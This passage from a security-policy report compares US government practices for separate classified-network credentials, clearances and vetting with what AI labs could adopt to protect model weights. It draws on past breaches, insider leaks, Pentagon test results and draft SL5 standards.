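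Steven Mnuchin, then the Treasury secretary, said the hackers had got into some of the Treasury's unclassified systems but officials saw no break-in to its classified ones. Login messages forged at the Treasury's office would not have been valid on a network with its own certificate authorities. But separate credentials would not have stopped administrators from installing the infected update on a classified network. If administrators had installed it, the hackers would have found it hard to use without an internet connection.

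### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

The recent breach most relevant to SIPRNet, the Secret network, was at the Defense Manpower Data Center. The center runs the personnel database that supplies most of the identity data used to issue SIPRNet tokens. *Pentagon personnel database breach exposes personal data of millions* (Cluley, 2026) reports that intruders had access to the center's files from October 2025 until July 16, 2026, when the center found and fixed a flaw in a file-sharing system. The files covered about 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died.

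An attacker who wanted a false SIPRNet token would need to change personnel records, but the public accounts of the breach describe people reading files. The center's letter to those affected refers to unauthorized users who accessed files containing personal information (Oliverio, 2026, *Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns*). Those files could still help an attacker choose a target or prepare an impostor to appear at an enrollment desk. No public evidence links the breach to a false token, but the breach shows that outsiders could stay inside the center's systems unnoticed for nine months.

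Two more cases became public in November 2026. *Hackers infiltrate Air Force systems, but it was more ‘nuisance’ than threat* (Phillips, 2026) describes a break-in to the Air Force's cloud computing system earlier in the year. An unnamed source told the Associated Press that the break-in had not affected classified or mission-critical systems.

The other case involved a network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyze public and commercial data. A CIA official quoted in Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) said, "No classified systems were impacted." *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026) reported that it was unclear who was responsible or how they got in, and that other agencies' information may also have been exposed.

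A breach of an unclassified system can do harm even if the intruders never reach classified ones. Cooper (2026), in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, points out that public data can give analysts significant insight, especially when combined with secret intelligence. Analysts' searches could also reveal their interests to an adversary.

### When Microsoft's separate keys failed

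The theft of US officials' email in 2023 is a better test of separate credentials, because the thieves could reach the mail servers over the internet. The most detailed account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that examined major incidents for the US government.

A hacking group linked to China got into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A National Security Council spokesperson said at the time that the intrusion had affected unclassified systems.

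The hackers forged login messages with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, so they did not need anyone's password.

Microsoft had separate keys for consumer and business accounts, and the key the hackers obtained should have worked only for consumer email. But a second flaw made the business mail system accept it too. Together, the two failures gave the hackers access to what the board called "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

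This is the same kind of mistake as adding the unclassified root to a SIPRNet server's trust store. Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed, so the key was still usable more than two years later. When the board finished its review in March 2024, the company still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

If the business system had rejected the consumer key, the hackers could not have used it to read government mailboxes. They could still have read any personal mail that officials kept in consumer accounts. So separate keys could have prevented most of the harm to the government even without network isolation, but only if someone had checked that the business system rejected the consumer key.

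### Malware on the classified networks

In 2008, malicious software reached the military's classified networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, later explained that someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. He said in remarks republished by CHDS, a homeland security school, that before the attack "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated."

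Lynn said the software spread undetected on both kinds of network (Associated Press, 2010). He called the breach the most significant ever of US military computers. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that investigators first noticed it when a program deep inside a classified network tried to send coded messages back to its creator.

Separate credentials did not keep the software out, because it ran on computers that authorized people were already using and did not need its own login. Tokens would not have stopped it either, since a person with valid logins on both networks can carry a drive between them. The incident may help explain why the Air Force investigates when someone puts an unclassified smart card into a badly configured SIPRNet workstation.

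Isolation probably did more to limit the damage. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* argues that the software could do little to compromise secrets because SIPRNet and JWICS, the Top Secret network, are only very thinly connected to the public internet. It also questions Lynn's description of the attack as a foreign spy operation. The program was a version of a common worm that the security firm Symantec had rated "Very Low" risk in 2007.

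That dispute is about who was responsible and how much harm they could do. Neither side denies that the software crossed onto classified networks. The Pentagon responded to the software by banning thumb drives and similar devices from November 2008 to February 2010.

### Insiders with valid logins

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and gave them to WikiLeaks. The *Washington Post*, quoted by the national security blog emptywheel (2011), observed that the defenses built after 2008 had not prevented this.

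Manning used a valid account. SIPRNet tokens were still in their first trials that year, but a token would have given access to the same files as a password. The failure was that one analyst could read and carry away so much material. The October 2011 order to give every SIPRNet user a token would have made a later leaker easier to identify, but would not necessarily have made the leak harder.

Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator for the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of Top Secret documents in 2013. He had a valid login, but accounts differ on whether he also used other people's credentials. In November 2013, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that he had persuaded perhaps 20 to 25 colleagues to share their logins and passwords. Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking coworkers.

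In February 2014, the NSA gave Congress a narrower account. It said one civilian employee had admitted letting Snowden use the employee's certificate to reach information he could not otherwise open. The NSA also said Snowden had captured the employee's password without the employee's knowledge, which conflicts with Snowden's denial.

If the NSA's account is right, this was a failure of separation between two people on the same classified network. They had different permissions, but one could use the other's credential. A smart card makes a credential much harder to copy secretly, but its owner can still insert the card into a colleague's computer and enter the PIN.

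Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. He maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit and had a Top Secret clearance and valid access to JWICS. The U.S. Air Force's inspector general examined the unit's procedures and working environment separately from the criminal case. The findings are in the Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*.

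The inspector general found that Teixeira acted alone but that some supervisors knew about suspicious behavior and did not fully report it. They had seen Teixeira looking at intelligence unrelated to the job and told the airman to stop, but Teixeira kept the access. A person who repairs a system may need an administrator's login but not need to read everything stored on it. MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* describes the Air Force's response as steps to protect and regulate access to classified data.

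The latest cases involve similar access. Nathan Laatsch worked in the insider threat division of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs JWICS. In August 2026, he pleaded guilty to trying to give secrets to a foreign government (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*). According to a summary of the court documents by the security company Bastille (2025), Laatsch took information out of a secure facility and left a thumb drive for an FBI agent posing as a foreign official. Some of the documents on the drive were marked Top Secret.

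In October 2026, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) alleges that Brinksman, a systems developer with a Top Secret clearance, gave classified information to a romantic partner who intended to publish it. Prosecutors say Brinksman reached "far outside his own duties" to get it. They have not yet proved this in court.

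EconoTimes' *FBI Alleges Contractor Leaked Information Reflected in Five Classified Reports* (2026) explains that investigators compared records of Brinksman's access to five reports with later articles. If the allegations are true, the login system let Brinksman open reports unrelated to the job but also recorded who had opened them. Such records require each person to have their own credential, but it can be the same one they use for office email.

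A second credential may still reduce insider risk indirectly, because enrollment gives managers a chance to refuse people who do not need access. Suppose one user in 100,000 leaks material each year. A network with 500,000 users, the number DoD planned for on SIPRNet, would expect five leakers a year. An AI lab that limited its weight enclave to 1,000 people would expect one a century. The real rate at a lab could be much higher, because a foreign intelligence service could focus its recruitment on those 1,000 people.

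### What the Pentagon's testers found

DOT&E also looks for weaknesses in the certificate systems. During an assessment it sponsored in fiscal year 2016, a team acting as persistent hostile hackers found what DOT&E called "a significant PKI vulnerability".

DOT&E put its recommendations in a classified memo and did not say publicly which network the vulnerability affected. The vulnerability could have been in the unclassified certificate system, the SIPRNet one or a component they shared. A separate test of the SIPRNet token system that summer found several high-risk vulnerabilities, which testers were still evaluating when DOT&E published its annual report.

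The next major test ran from November 2020 to March 2021 and covered three systems. One issues SIPRNet tokens, and another issues certificates to devices on both SIPRNet and NIPRNet, the unclassified network. The third, the NIPRNet Enterprise Alternate Token System, issues NIPRNet tokens to people such as system administrators who need a credential besides their ordinary card.

DOT&E concluded that the alternate token system was "not secure against moderate cyber threats". Specifically, it could not withstand moderately capable "nearsiders" or highly capable outsiders. In Pentagon testing, a nearsider is usually someone who can get physically close to a system but has no authorized account on it.

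The system that issues administrators' separate tokens is a serious weakness because an attacker who compromises it may be able to gain administrators' powers without stealing anyone's everyday login.

DOT&E later rated the SIPRNet token system "survivable", meaning it could withstand the attacks in the test, and the device system "not survivable" against moderately capable attackers. By fiscal year 2024, the program had fixed all but one of the problems in the device system and many of those in the alternate token system. Testers examined the alternate token system again in July 2024, and DOT&E planned to put the results in a classified report.

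The good result for the SIPRNet token system is some of the most direct public evidence for the separate infrastructure. But it covers the issuing system and does not show what would happen if an attacker tried an unclassified credential on every SIPRNet server. DOT&E also said new tests would be needed as the agencies move their certificate systems to cloud hosting.

All three systems had trouble getting revocation lists within the required time. DOT&E warned that people might therefore be able to enter restricted systems with revoked certificates. The CNSS rules already allow long delays, and these problems could have made the delays longer.

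### How much credit do separate credentials deserve?

The table compares the main cases by the credentials involved. "Classified" means the government's classified networks, except in the Microsoft case, where the relevant boundary was between consumer and business email.

| Case | Credentials used | Valid across the boundary? | Did separate credentials make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department (2014, 2018) and Joint Staff (2015) | Not public | Office logins should not be | Unknown, because the hackers had no known route |
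| SolarWinds (2020) | Forged office logins at some victims | Should not be | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Microsoft email (2023) | Logins forged with a consumer key | Yes, because of a flaw | They should have, but the software did not enforce the separation |
| Personnel data center, Air Force cloud and CIA network (2025–2026) | Not public | Office logins should not be | Unknown |
| Classified malware (2008) | None needed to enter | Authorized users were already logged in | No |
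| Manning, Teixeira and Laatsch | Their own | Yes | No |
| Snowden | Own login and, according to the NSA, a colleague's | Yes | No |
| Brinksman (alleged) | Own login | Yes | No, although access records helped investigators |

No intruder in the break-ins to government office systems is known to have reached a SIPRNet login screen and failed because an office credential did not work there. Such a case would isolate the effect of separate credentials. Classified networks also have guarded rooms and no ordinary connection to the internet, and either can stop an intruder before they reach a login screen.

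A simple calculation shows how much this limits the evidence. In seven of the breaches above, officials either said that the hackers had not reached classified systems or described only unclassified systems as affected. Suppose isolation and guarded rooms would stop a share *q* of such intruders, and separate credentials would stop all the rest. The probability that all seven would be kept out of classified systems is then 1 with separate credentials and, if the cases are independent, *q*⁷ without them.

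If *q* is 95 percent, *q*⁷ is about 0.70. The government would have had about a 70 percent chance of the same clean record without separate credentials, so the record is weak evidence that they helped. If *q* is only 50 percent, the chance falls to about 0.8 percent, and the record is strong evidence that they helped. Nobody outside the government knows what *q* is. It is probably high for remote hackers, because the networks have limited connections to the internet, and probably much lower for someone who can get into the building.

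The Washington Times (2010) reported that most of the thousands of daily attempts to break into US government systems targeted unclassified networks. Fewer known break-ins on the classified SIPRNet could therefore reflect fewer attempts. Isolation may itself reduce attempts, since hackers tend to attack what they can reach.

The calculation assumes that the officials were right, and some breaches go unnoticed for a long time. The intruders at the Defense Manpower Data Center went undetected for nine months. Staff at the Department of Homeland Security twice dismissed signs of an intrusion on an information-sharing network as false alarms before confirming it in 2026, according to *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Microsoft learned of the 2023 email theft from the State Department, which could detect the theft only because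 it had paid for a license that included the necessary log.

Classified networks may have better monitoring, but the government can also keep what it finds secret. The 2008 infection remained classified until Lynn described it in August 2010. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that when an internal NSA network went offline in November 2026, the agency blamed routine maintenance and gave no details of the cause or extent. Officials said they had no evidence of hostile activity, and there is no public reason to think otherwise, but outsiders could not check.

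The same uncertainty applies to the Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic, where the weights stayed safe but nobody has said which defenses protected them. The Microsoft theft is probably more useful evidence for an AI lab than the government's clean record, because Microsoft's consumer and business systems were both reachable over the internet and one failed key check had large consequences. A lab could test its own separation more directly by giving trusted testers a connection to the weight enclave and a full set of office logins, then checking whether any of those logins worked there.

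## What does a security clearance add, and what could a private employer use instead?

The officer who enrolls a SIPRNet user relies on an earlier judgment by government investigators and adjudicators that the person can be trusted. An AI lab could copy the enrollment desk, the tokens and the certificate authority, but it would have to make that judgment itself, with fewer records and weaker legal powers.

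### What a clearance supplies

Before investigating a person, agencies set the level of vetting for the position, based partly on how much damage someone in it could do, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. CNSS presumably had the same reason for requiring a deeper investigation of CA staff and auditors, who could forge credentials or hide the evidence, than of others in trusted roles.

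Applicants for a clearance fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire about their past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances and criminal record. Investigators compare the answers with FBI files, other government records and credit reports, and may interview people who know the applicant. Lying on the form is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. A private employer can ask many of the same questions, but it normally can't search FBI or intelligence files, and someone who lies to it usually risks only their job.

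An adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance, using published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and debt. RAND distinguishes this decision from two others in federal vetting: whether someone is fit for a job and whether they may hold a position of public trust. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, treats investigation and adjudication as separate occupations. A lab could copy this cheaply by giving the decision to someone outside the team that wants to hire the candidate.

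The government keeps checking people after it grants them a clearance. In what it calls continuous vetting, automated systems search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to events such as an arrest. Software is also speeding up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who describes AI making very small decisions and passing them up to a person.

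The government records clearances in a database that enrollment staff can query without reading anyone's file. This is probably the easiest part for a lab to reproduce. A list of 1,000 approved people with the date of each person's last check would be enough, as long as an intruder on the office network couldn't edit it.

Finally, people who misuse classified information face criminal penalties. Neither the penalties nor the vetting guarantees loyalty, since Manning, Snowden, Teixeira and Laatsch all had clearances.

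### Background reports and lie detectors

US employers may call an applicant's former managers, verify degrees and search court records. If an employer pays an outside company to compile a report, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to first tell the applicant in writing and get written permission. It must also give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. The act lets federal agencies delay providing the copy in some national security investigations, but private employers have no such exemption.

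Most leading labs have their headquarters in California. Under the state's law on outside investigations, an employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the applicant request a copy of the report, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

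An innocent applicant needs such a report to correct a mistake, like being confused with someone of the same name, even though a real spy could learn from it what had given them away.

Some intelligence agencies also screen staff with polygraphs. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from doing so. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the property and the employer has reasonable grounds for suspicion. The federal government may also test some employees of its defense and intelligence contractors. A lab therefore couldn't screen its weight custodians by polygraph, but it might be able to request tests after someone copied the weights. The ban on screening may matter little to labs, because the National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraphs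 were too inaccurate for screening federal employees.

### Citizenship and foreign staff

A lab generally can't adopt CNSS's rule that trusted staff must be US citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with more than three staff from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The Act makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship, so a lab may reserve a job for citizens if the job requires a clearance. The Act has no exception for protecting a commercial model.

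People on temporary work visas don't have this protection, although civil rights law still bars most employers from rejecting them because of their national origin.

A citizenship rule would also exclude many of the people who build the models. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are US citizens, so the rule would exclude fewer than 70 percent. The labs don't publish their own figures.

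Export law already limits what technology some foreign staff can see. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The rules exempt permanent residents and refugees as well as citizens, so they mostly affect people on temporary visas. The ban on citizenship discrimination doesn't protect people on those visas, so the two laws conflict less than they seem to. In 2023, the Justice Department warned employers that export rules do not by themselves justify hiring only citizens.

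These restrictions can take effect suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to let any foreign person use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and blocked its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on June 30. A lab that records export status at enrollment would at least know which employees had to lose access.

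Defense contractors, chip makers and universities have handled this problem for decades with technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security recommends that labs adapt them and match the vetting to the access:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts.
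- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the most thorough checks, with the government's clearance guidelines as a guide.

The second check comes from the rules on military technology. Under these rules, nationality alone need not disqualify someone, and companies instead look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties there. This check is fairer than a ban on foreigners, but it would still flag immigrants more often, because someone whose parents live in China is likely to visit and call them. A lab that automatically rejected everyone with such contacts might face a national-origin discrimination claim.

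Vetting won't settle every case, because some employees would also need an export license. Each person requires a separate application, and the lab must keep them away from the controlled work while they wait. For Chinese nationals, the government's policy is to deny licenses for military technology. Just Security suggests keeping them out of certain weapons-related tests instead of barring them from models entirely. Because a model can also produce controlled information on request, a lab should log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, as well as who opened which file.

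### Trade-secret law as a sanction

Someone who steals a lab's weights may go to prison even if the weights are not classified. The Economic Espionage Act sets a maximum of 10 years for stealing a trade secret and 15 years if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. Leaking national defense information also carries up to 10 years in many cases, but giving it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some circumstances, the death penalty.

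The laws differ more in what prosecutors must prove. An official can be convicted under the Espionage Act for losing defense information through gross negligence, whereas a trade-secret conviction requires intent. A lab could dismiss an employee who carelessly left model weights on an open server, but the employee would not have committed a crime under trade-secret law.

Information counts as a trade secret only if it gains value from being secret and its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it. Unpublished weights should easily meet the first condition. A separate login for the weight enclave would help with the second, because the lab could show a court that it had treated the weights differently from ordinary files. If a thief posted the weights publicly, the lab could still pursue the thief but would probably lose trade-secret protection against everyone else, whereas classified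 information stays classified after a leak.

The owner of a trade secret can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop a competitor from using it. A lab could use these remedies against a rival US company, but they probably do little to deter an agent who plans to leave the country with the weights.

### Five levels of trust without a clearance

The SL5 Task Force, which campaigns for labs to reach the highest level on RAND's scale, has proposed a private substitute for clearances. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) dates version 0.1 of the draft standard to March 2026, with an update on June 4. The draft assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for baseline company access to SenL-5 for the people who look after the weights. A separate framework document from November 2025 contains the detailed definitions, vetting procedures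 and decision criteria.

luiscosio, a Hacker News user who helped with the framework, explains that a lab first labels its assets, such as weights, training data and evaluation sets, and then ties each label to rules about access, logging and monitoring. The labels on the assets can then guide which level each job needs.

| Level | Screening | Duties in the access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form; periodic criminal checks | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring |
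| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and their references | Also acknowledge two-person rules and give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | As SenL-4, with the most intensive monitoring | Also follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's form but checked only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. A lab couldn't copy every question. For example, the government's form asks about some mental health conditions, but the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer.

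The completed forms would be worth stealing, since a foreign intelligence service could use them to find people with debts or vulnerable relatives. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. A lab that used such forms should probably keep them off its office network. It might also reasonably ask less than the draft does of staff who have no access to sensitive systems.

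The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if an employee changed jobs or monitoring turned up a concern. If an employee's circumstances changed at a random time, the next scheduled screening would come an average of 9 months later at SenL-1 and 6.5 months later at SenL-5. Both waits are shorter than the six years that can pass between in-person checks for a SIPRNet certificate, but the government also uses continuous vetting between those checks.

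Labs need both initial and repeated checks. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic tells investors that people seeking jobs under false identities have targeted it. The filing also warns that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join. An in-person document check may catch an applicant using a false identity, but only later monitoring can catch an employee who was honest when hired.

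It is harder to tell a foreign agent from an innocent person with a similar background. Suppose 1,000 people have access to a lab's weights and two of them secretly work for a foreign government. A check that catches half of such agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag one agent and about 50 innocent people. Government adjudicators may have intelligence files that help them pick out the agent. Without such files, the lab would have to choose between rejecting all 51 and clearing most of them on little evidence.

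The draft standard calls private vetting "inherently limited" and partly makes up for this by requiring two people for sensitive operations on the weights. Only one of the 499,500 possible pairs among those 1,000 people consists of both agents. This protection depends on the lab choosing the pairs, because two agents who knew about each other would volunteer to work together.

The draft leaves open two personnel questions that matter a lot to an international company: what screening would be equivalent for people who aren't US citizens or who work in foreign offices, and how much monitoring is feasible under the privacy laws of California and Illinois. RAND adds that protecting know-how against the most capable states could also require intensive vetting, possibly of many researchers who never handle the weights. It recommends limiting how many people know the whole of an important method,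 which would also reduce the number a lab has to vet.

### Vetting with government help

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which contains a later wording of the draft, describes two ways to vet people who may enter a weight enclave without an escort. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides. The task force expects this to give the strongest assurance but says it may need new legal authority. The other is the five-level system, which labs could run alone but which would benefit greatly from government information. The task force describes vetting at the highest levels as "an active area of research", so labs don't yet have a finished method to adopt.

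In June, the White House took a step toward the partnership by directing the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, or by early October (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as something the partnerships may include. It does not require the agencies to offer this help, give companies a right to it or specify which records the agencies would search.

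Just Security suggests that the government could keep its counterintelligence information and send the lab only a recommendation. This would avoid revealing the evidence to a suspected spy, and might reduce conflict with California's disclosure rules. But a lab that received only a "no" could not check the reasoning, and the employee could not respond to it. Clearance applicants can usually learn the reasons for a refusal and appeal, so a fair program for labs would need something similar.

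Congress could also give labs access to particular records, as it has for nuclear plant operators. Operators must fingerprint anyone who gets unescorted access, and the FBI checks the prints against its criminal records. A similar law would help labs find applicants who hide a conviction, but a foreign intelligence service is likely to choose recruits without one. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a broader national program that covers personnel security as well as hardware, software and buildings.

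### Why a lab can't buy a clearance

Companies that do classified work need a facility clearance, a government decision that the company may have access to classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that it needs access for a contract or similar work, since a company can't apply for itself. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines who owns and controls the company and clears certain senior managers. Foreign investment can delay approval until the company limits the investors' influence. The government pays for the investigations, so a lab can't get a clearance by paying for one.

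A lab with a facility clearance still could not use it to vet everyone who handles its commercial weights. The lab may request clearances only for employees who need classified information for their work, and the rules forbid it from building up a reserve of cleared staff. The facility clearance would not make the weights classified either. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, controls or has had someone produce for it, which excludes a model that a company built for its own customers.

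If the lab let only its cleared employees look after the commercial weights, this could amount to the citizenship rule that the law forbids, because normally only citizens can get a clearance.

Several labs do have a route to sponsorship. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified networks, it said engineers and safety researchers with clearances would take part. The companies have published little about how many of their employees hold clearances, or whether any of those employees also control access to the weights of commercial models.

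A lab that relied on this route would also need to stay in the government's favor. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the federal government blacklisted Anthropic over national security concerns. If an agency ends a lab's classified work, the lab no longer has a reason to hold clearances, however well it protects its models.

Labs have hired people with government experience. Constantin, summarizing a *Financial Times* report, writes that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that a former FBI official runs its corporate security. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and says it has strict vetting and monitoring. These recruits know how government vetting works, but they no longer have the government's powers to do it. Officials who leave lose their access to classified information and to the government's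 files. A new employer can restore their access to classified information only if it has a facility clearance and classified work for them to do.

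## Which practices could an AI lab adopt, and what would they require?

An AI lab could copy most of the government's credential practices using commercial equipment and a few part-time staff. It would need substitutes for clearances, NSA-approved hardware and government inspection. A few things are not available to it at all. The public standards for labs offer little help with staff logins because they focus on buildings, networks and chips.

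### What standards and labs say about staff logins

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to attack a lab's weights. A later essay by Nevo sorts them into nine categories, including credential theft, which covers tricking staff out of a login, guessing passwords, using exposed logins, and turning limited access into wider access. A separate enclave credential helps most against these attacks and does little against bribery, an armed break-in, or a flaw in the enclave's own software.

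Another category covers ways around the main defenses, such as a less secure copy of the weights or an alternative login with weaker checks. Even if a lab's enclave has an excellent login, an attacker could steal the weights from a forgotten copy on an office server.

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends that labs let only authorized users start or change a training run, and that they limit who can enter areas with sensitive data. A lab could follow both recommendations and still use its office login for everything.

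*SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for developing models on a network with no outside connections and keeping the weights in enclaves inside that network. Hardware at each enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabit per second, even a thief with a valid login would need about six months to copy them out.

The draft's section on identification has only one control, which covers AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. Each accelerator in an enclave needs an identity built into its hardware. Accelerators must authenticate each other without relying on their host computers before they exchange data. The section has no matching rule for staff.

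The draft covers chip identities but not staff logins because it includes only measures that a lab must plan years ahead. A chip maker has to design an identity into a chip before manufacturing it, whereas a lab can buy login tokens in weeks. The draft also states that SL5 needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards, so the omission doesn't mean staff logins are unimportant.

The rules for staff will probably come from Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle Secret information. The *SL5 Control Catalog* uses IL6 as its starting point. IL6 combines several sets of requirements, including the government's strictest for unclassified cloud services and CNSS's for national security systems. The catalog is a draft, and a detailed mapping from IL6 is planned for a later revision.

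A lab would have to adapt IL6, which assumes that users can get government credentials. CNSS allows NSS PKI certificates only for US government business, so a lab would have to build its own equivalent. The general catalog of controls underlying IL6, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires more than one factor at login, such as a security key and a PIN. But an office login through single sign-on can meet that requirement, so a lab could comply without giving the enclave its own credentials.

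The labs have also published little about whether access to model weights requires a separate login. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced more than 100 controls, including a limit on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorize access to weights. The announcement did not say whether staff use their office login to reach the systems that hold the weights. Nevo criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for some models that could help cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for making no concrete security commitments. Those criticisms concern plans from early 2025, and a lab's practice can be better than its published promises.

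The new *SL5 Standard for AI Security* thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for their contributions, but notes that this does not imply they endorse all of it.

### What a lab can copy, replace or not get

| Government practice | For a lab | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own root CA, with no office root in the trust store | Copy | The software and algorithms are public |
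| Separate tokens and accounts | Copy | Tokens are cheap, and a lab controls its own directory |
| In-person enrollment | Copy | Most users work in a few buildings, near people who know them |
| Distinct credentials for administrators and enrollment staff | Copy | Needs only a few extra tokens |
| Separation of duties and two-person control of CA keys | Copy | Needs a minimum number of staff, however few the users |
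| Mass revocation after a registrar is compromised | Copy | Needs a record of who approved each credential |
| Security clearance | Replace with a vetting level | A lab can't search government files |
| NSA-approved hardware | Replace with certified commercial hardware | NSA approval is for Secret networks |
| Government audit | Replace with an outside firm | CNSS already allows private auditors |
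| Government approval of secure rooms | Replace with internal or outside inspection | No agency has to inspect a commercial lab |
| NSS PKI certificates | Not available | Only for US government business |
| NSA Type 1 network encryptors | Not available without government help | Only for government and its contractors |
| Criminal penalties for careless handling | Not available | Trade-secret law requires intent |

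The first six practices need no legal authority, so a lab could start on them immediately. The main difficulty is maintaining them. For example, someone could add the office root certificate to a trust store, so the lab would need software that checks every trust store and reports changes.

The SL5 draft requires encryptors that connect a lab's buildings to meet at least Level 3 of the four levels in the government's current FIPS 140 test. Level 3 requires protection against physical tampering, and a lab could reasonably use the same level for its CA hardware. But certification shows only that a product passed a published set of tests. In 2017, researchers found that widely used Infineon security chips, some of them in certified products, generated weak keys. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

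The NSA may know of attacks that the public tests don't cover. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists the choice between Level 3 and the NSA's Type 1 equipment as an open question. In the meantime, it requires two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Buying tokens from two makers wouldn't give the same protection, because a thief would need to defeat only one of the two, but it would let a lab withdraw one model without locking everyone out.

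A lab would lose less by replacing the government auditor, because CNSS already lets a private firm audit a certificate authority if the firm is independent, does such audits regularly and did not help build or maintain the system. A lab could adopt those conditions word for word. CNSS also requires an audit of registration officers within a year if their staff changes, which matters to a small team where one resignation can remove half the experience.

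Approval of secure rooms is weaker because the SL5 draft lets a lab's own chief security officer certify them. The draft acknowledges that this may not provide meaningful assurance. A security chief who reports to executives who want to meet a launch date has a reason to be lenient. A lab could also have its outside auditor inspect the rooms.

### Which systems need the second login

A separate login protects the weights only if it covers every system that can reach them. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, identifies two such systems that labs could easily miss.

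The first is checkpoint storage. During a long training run, software regularly saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that the run can resume after a failure. A late checkpoint may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. The foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

The second is the management network. Servers contain small controllers that let administrators restart the server or replace its basic software remotely. An intruder who takes over these controllers may be able to spread across a cluster without logging in to the enclave as a user. If administrators use office credentials to reach the controllers, an intruder who steals those credentials still has a way into the enclave. The foundation puts this network in the most sensitive category and recommends isolating it.

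Under these recommendations, a lab would have to issue tokens to the engineers who maintain storage and servers, as well as to the researchers who work with the models.

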